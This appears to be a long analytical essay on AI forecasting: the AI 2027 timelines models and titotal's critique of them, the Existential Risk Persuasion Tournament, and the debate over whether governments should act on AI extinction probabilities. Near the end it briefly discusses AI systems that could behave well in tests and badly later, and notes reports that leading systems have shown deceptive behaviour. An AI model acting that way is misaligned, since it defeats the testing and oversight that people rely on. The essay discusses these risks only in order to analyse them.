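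A system that does well on RE-Bench would still lack much of what a superhuman coder needs. The forecasters listed the missing abilities and estimated how many months each would take to develop at the pace of 2024. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. These were the medians, in months:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long coding tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
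| Very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, no automatic feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Only the first row and the one for cost and speed draw on much data. Lifland's estimate of six months for vague goals shows where the other estimates come from. He guessed that removing automatic scores would set AI back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10, because vague goals are a bigger problem than missing scores, and then by 10% to 50%, because earlier progress would have solved part of the problem. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine the ranges, got 0.8 to 45 months, and kept the answer because it seemed roughly right. This is a reasonable way to write down a guess, but the top of the range is 56 times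 the bottom.

The same method gave dates four or five years apart when different people supplied the estimates. FutureSearch endorsed the method in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, but its median was January 2032, compared with 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. Leaving aside month-long tasks, FutureSearch's median gap estimates add up to about 62 months, compared with 25 for Lifland and 17 for Jurkovic, though adding medians gives only a rough guide to the median total.

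The forecasters also adjusted for factors that neither method included, such as geopolitics, and gave final medians of 2030 (Lifland), 2028 (Jurkovic) and 2033 (FutureSearch). They published no calculation for this adjustment.

### titotal's critique and the replies

In June 2025, titotal, a computational physicist, reviewed both the write-up and the code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objecting less to particular values than to the models' structure. Lifland replied in the comments within hours, and the AI Futures Project answered at length that December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

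The criticism focused mainly on the accelerating curve. "Superexponential" means only "faster than exponential," which describes infinitely many curves, and titotal argued that the write-up did not support this particular one. titotal also reported an experiment by a Reddit user who lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. With that change, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

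In the formula, starting 60 billion times lower adds about 36 doublings. These would take over 13 years on the steady curve, but they delay Jurkovic's threshold by only 15 months on the accelerating one.

The *Response* has a fair answer to this experiment. It ties the ease of each doubling to how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, which the experiment left unchanged. Working backwards from a 4.5-month doubling at a 15-minute horizon gives a first doubling of about 16 years at 15 nanoseconds. Changing both inputs avoids the absurd result, but it doesn't show that progress accelerates or that 10% is the right rate.

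The AI 2027 timelines forecast relies on two conceptual arguments that AI's time horizon will grow faster than exponentially. One starts from the definition of a time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can do by how long they take people. If AI eventually beats people at coding tasks of every length, its horizon is infinite. Steady doubling never gets there, so at some point growth must be faster than exponential. titotal found the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable, since taken literally it means a task that would take a person forever. Under the forecast's definition, it only means that AI's success rate never falls below 80% on anything a person can do, which is a more sensible claim.

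Even so, the argument is about the end of the growth curve, while the forecast depends on the next few years. The *Response* concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, though it considers this less likely.

They also argue that long tasks depend mainly on general skills such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. An AI system that has these skills for a one-year project may need little more for a two-year project, whereas short tasks each require specialised knowledge. titotal expected the opposite, because AI systems learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. Neither side had measurements of tasks this long.

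Lifland tested the curve against his own intuition. He estimated how much harder or easier each doubling should be, based on coding projects he had done, without looking at what his answers would imply. He expected substantial acceleration to begin at horizons somewhere between weeks and months, and concluded that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons, which supports part of titotal's complaint. The forecasters kept the curve because they found no better one that was as simple. They also said they should have given acceleration more than the original 45%.

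titotal also showed how little METR's data could settle. With only 11 data points, an accelerating curve and a gentler alternative fitted almost equally well, yet by 2030 the first gave an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story for ignoring or stressing certain points. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from under a year away to ten years away, or never. titotal endorsed none of them. The AI Futures Project agreed with this part and said it would have been at home on its own blog. Both sides therefore accept that the data do not pick out the curve, and they differ over whether judgement should fill the gap.

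The choice greatly affects the conclusion. In his reply beneath titotal's critique, Lifland said his revised models gave roughly a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. He said the chance would be significantly lower, but still above 10%, for someone sure that doublings don't get easier by themselves.

#### A bug in the code

titotal ran the calculation backwards to see whether it matched the past. It implied that AI progress was already about 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster. titotal blamed the equation. The authors later found that the code did not contain the equation Lifland had meant to use.

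In the AI 2027 timelines forecast, AI speeds up algorithmic progress from 1.1 times its rate without AI to 8.5 times. Lifland had intended the extra speed, which is the multiplier minus 1, to grow exponentially from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through, the extra speed would be the square root of 0.1 × 7.5, or 0.87, for a multiplier of 1.87. The code instead made the whole multiplier grow exponentially, which gives 3.06 halfway. Extended back in time, the code's multiplier eventually falls below 1, which would mean early AI tools slowed research down.

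Correcting this would have moved the median of the time-horizon method by about nine months. The AI Futures Project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Their suggested improvements, along with a few smaller changes, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered his probability for the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

The authors called such corrections normal for a young field. That may be so, but the median was two years and four months away when they published the forecast, and the corrections nearly doubled the time remaining. The next version will probably contain errors too, in either direction. Not all of the shift came from bugs. According to notes now included in Lifland and Jurkovic's write-up, the biggest change in a May 2025 revision was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months to the median. The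 original 80% interval allowed for this kind of structural uncertainty only by accident.

With the bug fixed, the accelerating curve matches past horizons much better and the steady curve matches them worse. The *Response* admits that the good match was lucky, because nobody had tested it before publication. The match is still mild evidence for the model, since the parameters were not adjusted to produce it.

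#### The ceiling that came from a guess

The logistic curve for RE-Bench needs a ceiling, which is hard to estimate while scores are still rising. When titotal used a program to fit the ceiling to the data, it came out only slightly above the scores AI had already reached. Lifland replied that this was plainly wrong, because METR's reference solutions score 1.0 and AI had got only about halfway there.

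He was right to reject that fit, but his own ceiling was still a guess. The write-up put it at about 2.0 and reported that changing it by 0.25 moved the date by around half a year. titotal pointed out that every value in that range is above 1.5, the threshold for success. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach that threshold. The sensitivity analysis looked reassuring because it didn't include any ceiling below 1.5. The forecasters have since clarified that their claim applied only to the range they tested.

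The simulation did not use the fitted curve. The forecasters instead entered their own ranges for the date, September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. titotal at first accused them of leaving these ranges out of the write-up, then found them in a table and apologised, but maintained that readers would think the curve had produced the result. The forecasters said the curve had informed their judgement, and they revised the text to make it clearer. They defended adjusting a statistical fit by judgement, which is common practice in forecasting, but agreed that the RE-Bench stage served little purpose and attributed this to a lack of time.

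#### The graph that came from somewhere else

The *AI 2027* website showed past time horizons together with a steep curve rising to the superhuman coder. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. When titotal asked which version of the model had produced the curve, Lifland confirmed that none had; he had meant it as a rough illustration. Meanwhile, two of its authors had posted new measurements of OpenAI's systems against the curve and described them as support for the forecast.

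The team later discovered that the curve didn't match its caption either, because the code had made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier. The *Response* apologises but argues that the mistake made the new measurements look less impressive than they should have, because the illustrative curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the real model.

This is probably correct about the direction, since fast growth in 2025 was some evidence for earlier dates regardless of which curve the posts showed. But the posts invited readers to treat a good match as a success for the model, which it couldn't be because the curve was drawn separately. The authors also acknowledge that the new measurements mostly concerned how fast the horizon was doubling and gave little evidence about whether the doublings were getting faster.

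### Did the scenario depend on the model?

Some defenders thought the critique was misdirected. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that the authors had never derived the scenario from the timelines model. He compared the model to a quick estimate in the middle of a blog post to check that an idea isn't crazy, and wondered whether it would have been better to publish the scenario without the supplements. Lifland's account of the project's purpose is consistent with this. He said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wrote *AI 2027* because it knew of no good scenarios that tried to follow events all the way through.

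Kokotajlo considered Habryka's description too dismissive. By his account, the team worked on the scenario and the supplements at the same time. It chose 2027 because that was his median for AGI, based on general arguments and a crude early version of the benchmarks-and-gaps method. The later modelling and some new evidence moved his median to 2028. The team considered shifting the story by a year but decided that this would be a lot of work and wouldn't change the implications. Instead, it added a front-page footnote describing the scenario as "something like our mode", or most likely case (quoted in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*). Kokotajlo added that the team would have rewritten the story if it had concluded from the model that 2027 was implausible.

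Lifland estimated that the timelines model had received about 5% as much effort as the scenario. Dozens of people, perhaps hundreds, commented on drafts of the scenario, but he thought almost none of them had looked at the timelines write-up, and none had raised titotal's objections.

If this defence is right, the scenario never rested on the model, so flaws in the model do little to weaken the scenario and the model does little to support it. Nobody can consistently use the simulations to show that 2027 is a serious forecast and then say they were never important when someone finds errors in them.

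How strongly the model's result supports a 2027 arrival depends on how likely the model was to give that result even if the claim were false. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance that superhuman coders will arrive around 2027. Suppose also that the model had a 90% chance of giving a date near 2027 if that is true, and a 70% chance if it is false, because the authors already expected 2027 and chose the parameters themselves. A result near 2027 then raises the reader's estimate only to 24%. If the chance of getting that result when the claim is false were 30% instead, the estimate would rise to 43%.

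The real figure is hard to know. Lifland said he had tried not to choose parameters that would confirm his existing views, but had probably done so to some extent. But the modelling also changed both his and Kokotajlo's dates, so it did more than confirm what they already believed. FutureSearch's forecasters, who had not written the scenario, got 2032 from the preferred method, which suggests that a different team could easily have reached a date other than 2027.

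That leaves METR's trend, which is real evidence that AI is improving quickly at software tasks, and some well-informed people's opinions about what will follow, which deserve some weight. But the scenario, the simulations and the authors' stated medians largely reflect the same judgement, so treating them as separate reasons to expect early AGI counts that judgement several times.

The AI 2027 website called the scenario a "best guess" informed by trend extrapolations and other work, and the authors never claimed the kind of support that a physicist would expect. The timelines write-up did not include a similar caveat until December 2025, when they added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". Lifland had hesitated to add it because he feared that some readers would then dismiss the forecast altogether. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply by another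 blogger, accepted most of titotal's technical analysis and objected mainly to the confidence of the philosophical conclusions.

### What the successor changed

At the end of 2025 the team replaced both methods with the AI Futures Model, which covers the arrival of automated coding and the acceleration that might follow. It no longer includes the RE-Bench stage. Readers can change the parameters on a web page and see the effect, which addresses titotal's complaint that the team had not looked closely enough at individual runs of the old model.

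The new model relates the time horizon to "effective compute" instead of calendar time. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms, so reducing the computation an algorithm needs to a tenth counts the same as using ten times as many chips. The old model did something similar by measuring progress in months at the 2024 pace. Using effective compute makes it easier to see and dispute the assumptions about investment, chips and research separately from the assumption about how horizons grow.

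The *Response* still uses an accelerating curve, in which each doubling of the horizon requires a fixed fraction of the increase in effective compute that the previous doubling required. The median for that fraction is now 0.92 instead of 0.90. At 0.92, all future doublings together require 1 / (1 − 0.92), or 12.5, times the increase required for the first of them.

If the horizon's first doubling requires effective compute to double once, the horizon becomes infinite after 12.5 doublings of effective compute, an increase of about 6,000 times. That increase takes a little over four years if effective compute doubles every four months, and more than eight years if investment slows and each doubling takes eight months. The date when the horizon becomes infinite now depends on how fast effective compute grows, but the increase required is still fixed.

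The AI 2027 timelines forecast also tightens the definition of the horizon. To succeed at a task, an AI system must finish as quickly as a typical human on the project and use no more than its share of the computing power. METR's tests have no such rule. The forecast predicts that the rule will matter more as AI gets better at turning extra computation into better results, since a system could otherwise reach a long horizon by spending more than a human would cost.

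The 0.92 fraction matters as much as the 10% did. Raising it to 0.95 increases the total time from 12.5 to 20 times the length of the first doubling, and at 1 the horizon never becomes infinite. The *Response* explains that the forecasters rejected much lower values, such as 0.7, because those values fit the past badly and look too aggressive beside other extrapolations. To choose among the remaining values, they relied largely on Lifland's sense of how coding projects get harder as they get longer.

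## The case that governments should not act on these numbers

*AI 2027* could draw on METR's measurements, but estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction have much less to start from. In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should give such estimates no role in their decisions. They argue that nobody has justified any particular number well enough for a government to explain it to the people its laws would affect. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, and they don't object to forecasters studying the question or companies using the answers.

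### Three ways to justify a probability

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by counting past cases, deriving the probability from a trusted theory, or pointing to a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these methods works for AI extinction.

Counting past cases works well for car accidents, where the choice of data might change an insurer's estimate by 20%. It is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, gives the example of Greece, which seemed about to leave the euro in 2015. No country had ever done so, but a forecaster could still look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and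 Kapoor reply that these cases contain no information about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it, and most of the uncertainty is about those two questions.

With a good theory, astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity even though this has never happened. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. With data from nuclear tests, they can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. No comparable theory connects today's AI systems to a loss of control.

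The nearest substitute is to multiply a chain of judgements expressed as probabilities. Joseph Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computation Cotra drew on, did this for the period to 2070. Rose Hadshar sets out his figures in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute. He gave a 65% chance that AI systems able to plan and act strategically would become feasible, 80% that people would have strong incentives to use them, 40% that safe versions would be much harder to build than versions that merely look attractive, and 65% that some would then seek power in very damaging ways. The product is about 14%. Answers of 50%, 60%, 20% and 40% would give 2.4%, while 80%, 90%, 60% and 80% would give 35%. No experiment rules out any of these answers, none of which is outlandish.

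Errors in such chains can make the final estimate too high or too low. titotal recalls that in 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages. But a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his chances should be higher in the later ones.

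Without data or a theory, forecasters fall back on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of the probability of doom, including 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and around 20% from Elon Musk. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, who has himself given a range of 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

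The estimates vary widely partly because they have no natural limits. As titotal observes, someone who has never looked up the population of Tanzania can still rule out ten people and a trillion, but a probability could be one in ten or one in a hundred billion. A person who knows nothing about supervolcanoes might think it humble to give a 5% chance that Yellowstone will have a giant eruption within 50 years, but that is about 700 times the scientific estimate of roughly 1 in 14,000.

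### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether experts would agree if they had time, money and good opponents. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the best exercise of its kind. Roughly half of the 169 people recruited were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats. The rest were mostly "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record of forecasting politics and economics, usually no more than two years ahead.

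Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them over four stages. They wrote out their reasons, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations. The organisers could not pay people in 2022 for being right about 2100, so they used reciprocal scoring for distant questions. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and the closest predictions scored best.

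The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left, and it defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Hadshar gives these medians for disasters caused by AI:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

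The extinction figures come from 88 superforecasters but only 29 AI experts. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Among superforecasters, a quarter said 1% or more, and the lowest quarter of estimates were too close to zero to see on the institute's graph. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the estimates of a fairly worried expert and a fairly relaxed superforecaster therefore differed by a factor of at least 100.

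Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, after months of argument, neither side had materially moved the other. They think this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for confirmation of their views when there is little risk of embarrassment. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

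The tournament's format may partly explain why it didn't change more minds. Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, complained that the discussion was spread over 59 questions and that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning (quoted in Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament*, Astral Codex Ten). In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader cites dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Another quotes the report's finding that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long worried about AI. The same facts make it harder to treat 3% as the opinion of AI experts in general.

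Alexander also noticed that the two groups gave similar answers on climate change and on how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, where they used past data. They disagreed on global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. We would expect this pattern if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, and it is hard to attribute to the format, since the same people used the same format throughout.

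Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only a little of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and six times after it. Most of the disagreement is about what would happen once AGI exists, which is also the part of the question with the least to observe.

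The reciprocal scores do little to show whose estimates are more reliable. The fifth of participants who best predicted other people's answers also gave lower estimates, with medians for extinction by 2100 of 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts. But the second figure comes from five people, and the superforecasters were better only at predicting one another, which may only mean that they know one another well. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), which two of the tournament's organisers co-wrote, had warned beforehand that forecasting tournaments are "misaligned with the goal of producing actionable forecasts of existential risk". It proposed reciprocal scoring as part of the remedy.

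Although the two groups disagreed about whether the risk was 0.38% or 3%, both gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to avert extinction. They could therefore agree on a question closer to a decision without first settling the size of the risk. But the question assumed that the resources would go to reducing some extinction risk, so the answers don't show that AI deserves them more than, say, ordinary medical research does.

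### Could a track record expose an exaggerator?

Forecasting records don't yet give governments a reason to trust one group over the other. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two were about equally accurate on the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the other group did. Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that no realistic track record could reveal that a forecaster systematically exaggerates rare risks.

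Two common ways to score a forecast are the logarithmic score and the Brier score. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Someone who gives rain an 80% chance scores ln 0.8, or −0.22, if it rains and ln 0.2, or −1.61, if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The same forecast therefore scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a lower Brier score is better.

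Narayanan and Kapoor consider two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster, but they find that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of the better score under the logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect G's overestimates from data.

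These huge numbers depend on F and G forecasting different events. F's average score then depends mostly on how predictable its questions were and how the uncertain ones turned out, and that noise swamps G's small error. (The figures are, if anything, too low for this comparison.) But anyone comparing two forecasters would give them the same questions, as the tournament did. F and G would then have identical scores on the 99% of questions where the true probability is above 1%, and the noise from those questions would cancel.

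Only the rare events are left. Write ε for G's minimum of 0.01. When the true probability p is below ε, F's expected lead in the logarithmic score is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

Averaged over all questions, rare or not, this comes to about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per question. The variance of the difference between the two scores is also about ε²/4 per question. After N questions, F's expected lead is Nε²/4 and the standard deviation of that lead is the square root of the same number. For a 95% chance that F is ahead, the lead must be at least 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

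N = 4 × 1.645² / ε² ≈ 108,000

Under the Brier score, the expected lead per question is about ε³/3 and its variance is about ε⁴/3, so N is 3 × 1.645² / ε², or about 81,000 questions.

| | Different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | about a hundred million | about 108,000 |
| Brier score | about a trillion | about 81,000 |

The calculation assumes that F's lead follows a bell curve, which is a rough approximation because only about five of the rare events would happen. Without that assumption, the figure for the logarithmic score is nearer 140,000, still about a thousandth of the original estimate. Of those questions, 99% contribute nothing, so an examiner who could pick out the rare events in advance would need only about 1,400 questions.

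Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events that each really have a one-in-a-million chance. Almost certainly, none will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%, so the forecaster's figure would fail a standard statistical test. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong that habitual exaggeration of this kind is undetectable in principle.

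Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds in practice, because someone has to find the 300 events. An insurer might find enough floods or factory fires. But there are no resolved cases for AI extinction, and a person who is careful about floods might still exaggerate the danger from AI. They compare this with an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's record on elections would not be a reason to believe that prediction.

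Waiting for the outcome won't show which group was right either. The superforecasters' median forecast gives humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving to 2100, and the experts' gives 97%. Survival would therefore favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1, which is almost no evidence. Rejecting the experts' 3% risk of extinction at the 5% significance level would take about 100 independent worlds, all of which survived.

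Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring encourages forecasters to exaggerate. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that happens gets an infinite penalty, so they say someone with a wide range of estimates should report the higher end. They correct this in a footnote, where they give the best report as the mean of the range. A forecaster who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1%, 0.1% or 0.01% should report 0.37%. That is well above the middle value of 0.1%, but it isn't an exaggeration, because anyone betting on the event should use the same number.

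Narayanan and Kapoor are much more positive about forecasts that can eventually be checked. They say a good record of predicting when AI will reach particular milestones is a reason to trust a forecaster's next prediction of the same kind, provided the milestone is meaningful. When they wrote, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it nearly useless for policy, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. So their case against extinction estimates doesn't carry over to METR's time horizons, although the gap between tests and real work matters there too.

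### Reasons that citizens can examine

Besides questioning the forecasts' accuracy, Narayanan and Kapoor hold that "probabilities carry no authority by themselves". A tipster who gives odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't owe anyone an explanation, because people can ignore the tip. But a government that acts on a forecast uses its power over people who may disagree. Under a familiar liberal principle, it shouldn't limit their freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. It therefore has to explain the forecast, which it can do only if the forecaster has explained it first.

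Their example is a ban on releasing powerful AI systems openly for anyone to download and modify. Such a ban would harm the researchers and small companies that benefit from open systems. They could fairly ask why they should give up that benefit, and "the median expert said 3%" would be a poor answer if the experts couldn't explain how they arrived at 3%.

Better forecasting alone can't answer this objection, which would hold even if the number were correct. If a forecaster with a perfect record gave a 3% chance of extinction and refused to say why, a private investor might follow the forecaster anyway, but a legislature would still owe the public a reason that people could check and dispute.

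Officials also can't reliably tell from the numbers how worried the forecasters are. Lina Khan, then the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her view as techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for estimates about a thousand times lower. They think experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They worry more about officials who take the numbers literally. With billions of lives at stake, a made-up 1% estimate can seem to justify halting AI development, by reasoning close to Pascal's wager.

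However, the principle requires a reason for the law, and that reason may not depend on the number. A legislature could require companies to report dangerous test results because outsiders have no other way to learn about them. That is an open argument that a sceptic about extinction can accept. The legislature could even cite the disagreement over the number, arguing that a cheap measure is worth having whether the risk of extinction is 0.38% or 3%. An indefinite ban on training larger systems is much harder to defend without a specific claim about the danger, so the objection is strongest against that kind of law.

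People who would bear the risk of an AI disaster can ask for a justification just as those who would bear the cost of regulation can, and reasonable people also reject the forecast that AI will stay harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, put the burden of justification on whoever wants to restrict freedom. They set aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk, partly because they find the reasons to expect underestimation less persuasive and partly because people use high estimates to justify restrictions. They say low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny if somebody used them to justify restrictive policies.

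That is a reasonable default for a liberal state, but it is a political principle and doesn't follow from the facts about forecasting. Someone can accept every criticism of the numbers and still place the burden elsewhere if they think the state's duty to protect people is as strong as its duty to leave them alone.

### Uncertainty in both directions

Besides calling the numbers unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay says that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which it describes as unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk", meaning the risk of extinction or a similar disaster. A reader asked in the comments how they could know that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader also asked why the policies shouldn't have to do some good if the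 risk is high.

The objection is sound. If the evidence can't support 10%, it can't support one in a million either, and calling the risk "negligible" is also an estimate, though without a figure. Narayanan and Kapoor do have evidence of bias in one direction. People who fear AI are more likely to work on AI safety, and selective invitations can add to the bias. In a comment on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, one reader objected that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their shared views and given them memos to read before polling them. This is a reason to lower such a group's figure, but it doesn't establish whether the right figure is half as high or a thousandth as high.

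Molly Hickman, who co-wrote the tournament paper and was working at Metaculus at the time, defended stated probabilities more broadly. She argued that people make claims about the future anyway, and that words like "negligible" mean different things to different readers. Stating numbers also helps two people see where they disagree. She imagines one person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then cuts off the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of a catastrophe to one in a thousand. The second, who had given the attack an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%.

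The first person's numbers are inconsistent. If the attack had a 1% chance and would raise the risk of catastrophe to one in a thousand, the risk beforehand was at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, which is ten times what the person claimed. But Hickman's mistake illustrates her point, because nobody could have caught it if the person had only said "very unlikely" and then "less unlikely".

Hickman also values watching how a forecast changes. In December 2021 the Metaculus community gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The figure was 45% in late January and rose to 70% two weeks before the invasion, while newspapers disagreed about whether Russia would invade. But those forecasters could follow troop movements, and they had an answer within months. If the average estimate of the chance of AI extinction rises from 2% to 4%, people may have seen new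 evidence or may just have read more alarming articles, and no outcome will show which.

Her defence is convincing as an account of how people should argue about AI, but it doesn't give a government a number to put into a cost-benefit calculation. Another comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explains why even a good number might not be enough. As with Hinton's estimate, officials would still need to know how much a policy would change the risk. They can estimate this for asteroids by comparing the danger if nobody acts with the danger if one is deflected. AI has no baseline in which nobody acts, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful.

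Narayanan and Kapoor kept their position in a longer 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet rather than to a new species. According to the summary in Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they think AI risk probabilities lack the kind of foundation that insurers have in their data. Their essay instead recommends resilience, meaning measures that help society cope with surprises, and treats gathering evidence as a policy goal in its own right.

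In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts disastrously against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the risk may turn out to be exactly zero and that research could resolve the uncertainty. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation wouldn't remove much of the uncertainty.

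This is a good reason to pay for research, as it was with Keynes's unknown urn, but not to treat the risk as small in the meantime. Until the measurements came in, anyone deciding whether to prepare for YR4 had to use the 2% estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor do give reasons to expect the risk to be low. They argue that organisations test technology in minor roles before trusting it with important ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because someone asked for them quickly would never get control of a factory. The obvious difficulty is that an AI system could behave well in tests and badly later. They acknowledge that leading systems have already shown some deceptive behaviour, but they regard deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. Narayanan also makes a forecast of his own in slides for the World Bank under the same title, where he writes that there is work to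 do to prepare for catastrophic risks "but we're on track".

Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, which would limit who can build or obtain powerful AI, because it would concentrate the market and leave society less resilient. But they concede that it might help to contain a superintelligence, and that the open systems they favour risk unleashing one. A government choosing between these policies can decline to estimate the probability of uncontrollable superintelligence, but its choice still implies a limit on that probability. Suppose nonproliferation would prevent 20 times as much harm in a world with uncontrollable superintelligence as it would cause in a world where AI is a normal technology. Rejecting it then makes sense only if the probability of the first world is below 1 in 21, or just under 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor could avoid implying any such limit by showing that nonproliferation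 would do harm in both worlds, but their concession makes that harder to argue.

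## The case for letting uncertain models count

Narayanan and Kapoor's difficulty with nonproliferation illustrates a general argument for using models. A government relies on assumptions about the future whatever it does about AI, including doing nothing, and it can only choose whether to write them down. Epstein (2008) made this point about science as a whole in *Why Model?*. Anyone who pictures an epidemic spreading is already using a model, but its assumptions are hidden and nobody has checked whether they are consistent with each other.

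A legislator might vote against a law on AI and biological weapons because nobody has yet seen such harm. The vote makes sense if the harm is very unlikely, if a warning would leave enough time to legislate, or if the law wouldn't work. Opponents can't tell which of these assumptions to dispute until the legislator says which one the vote depends on.

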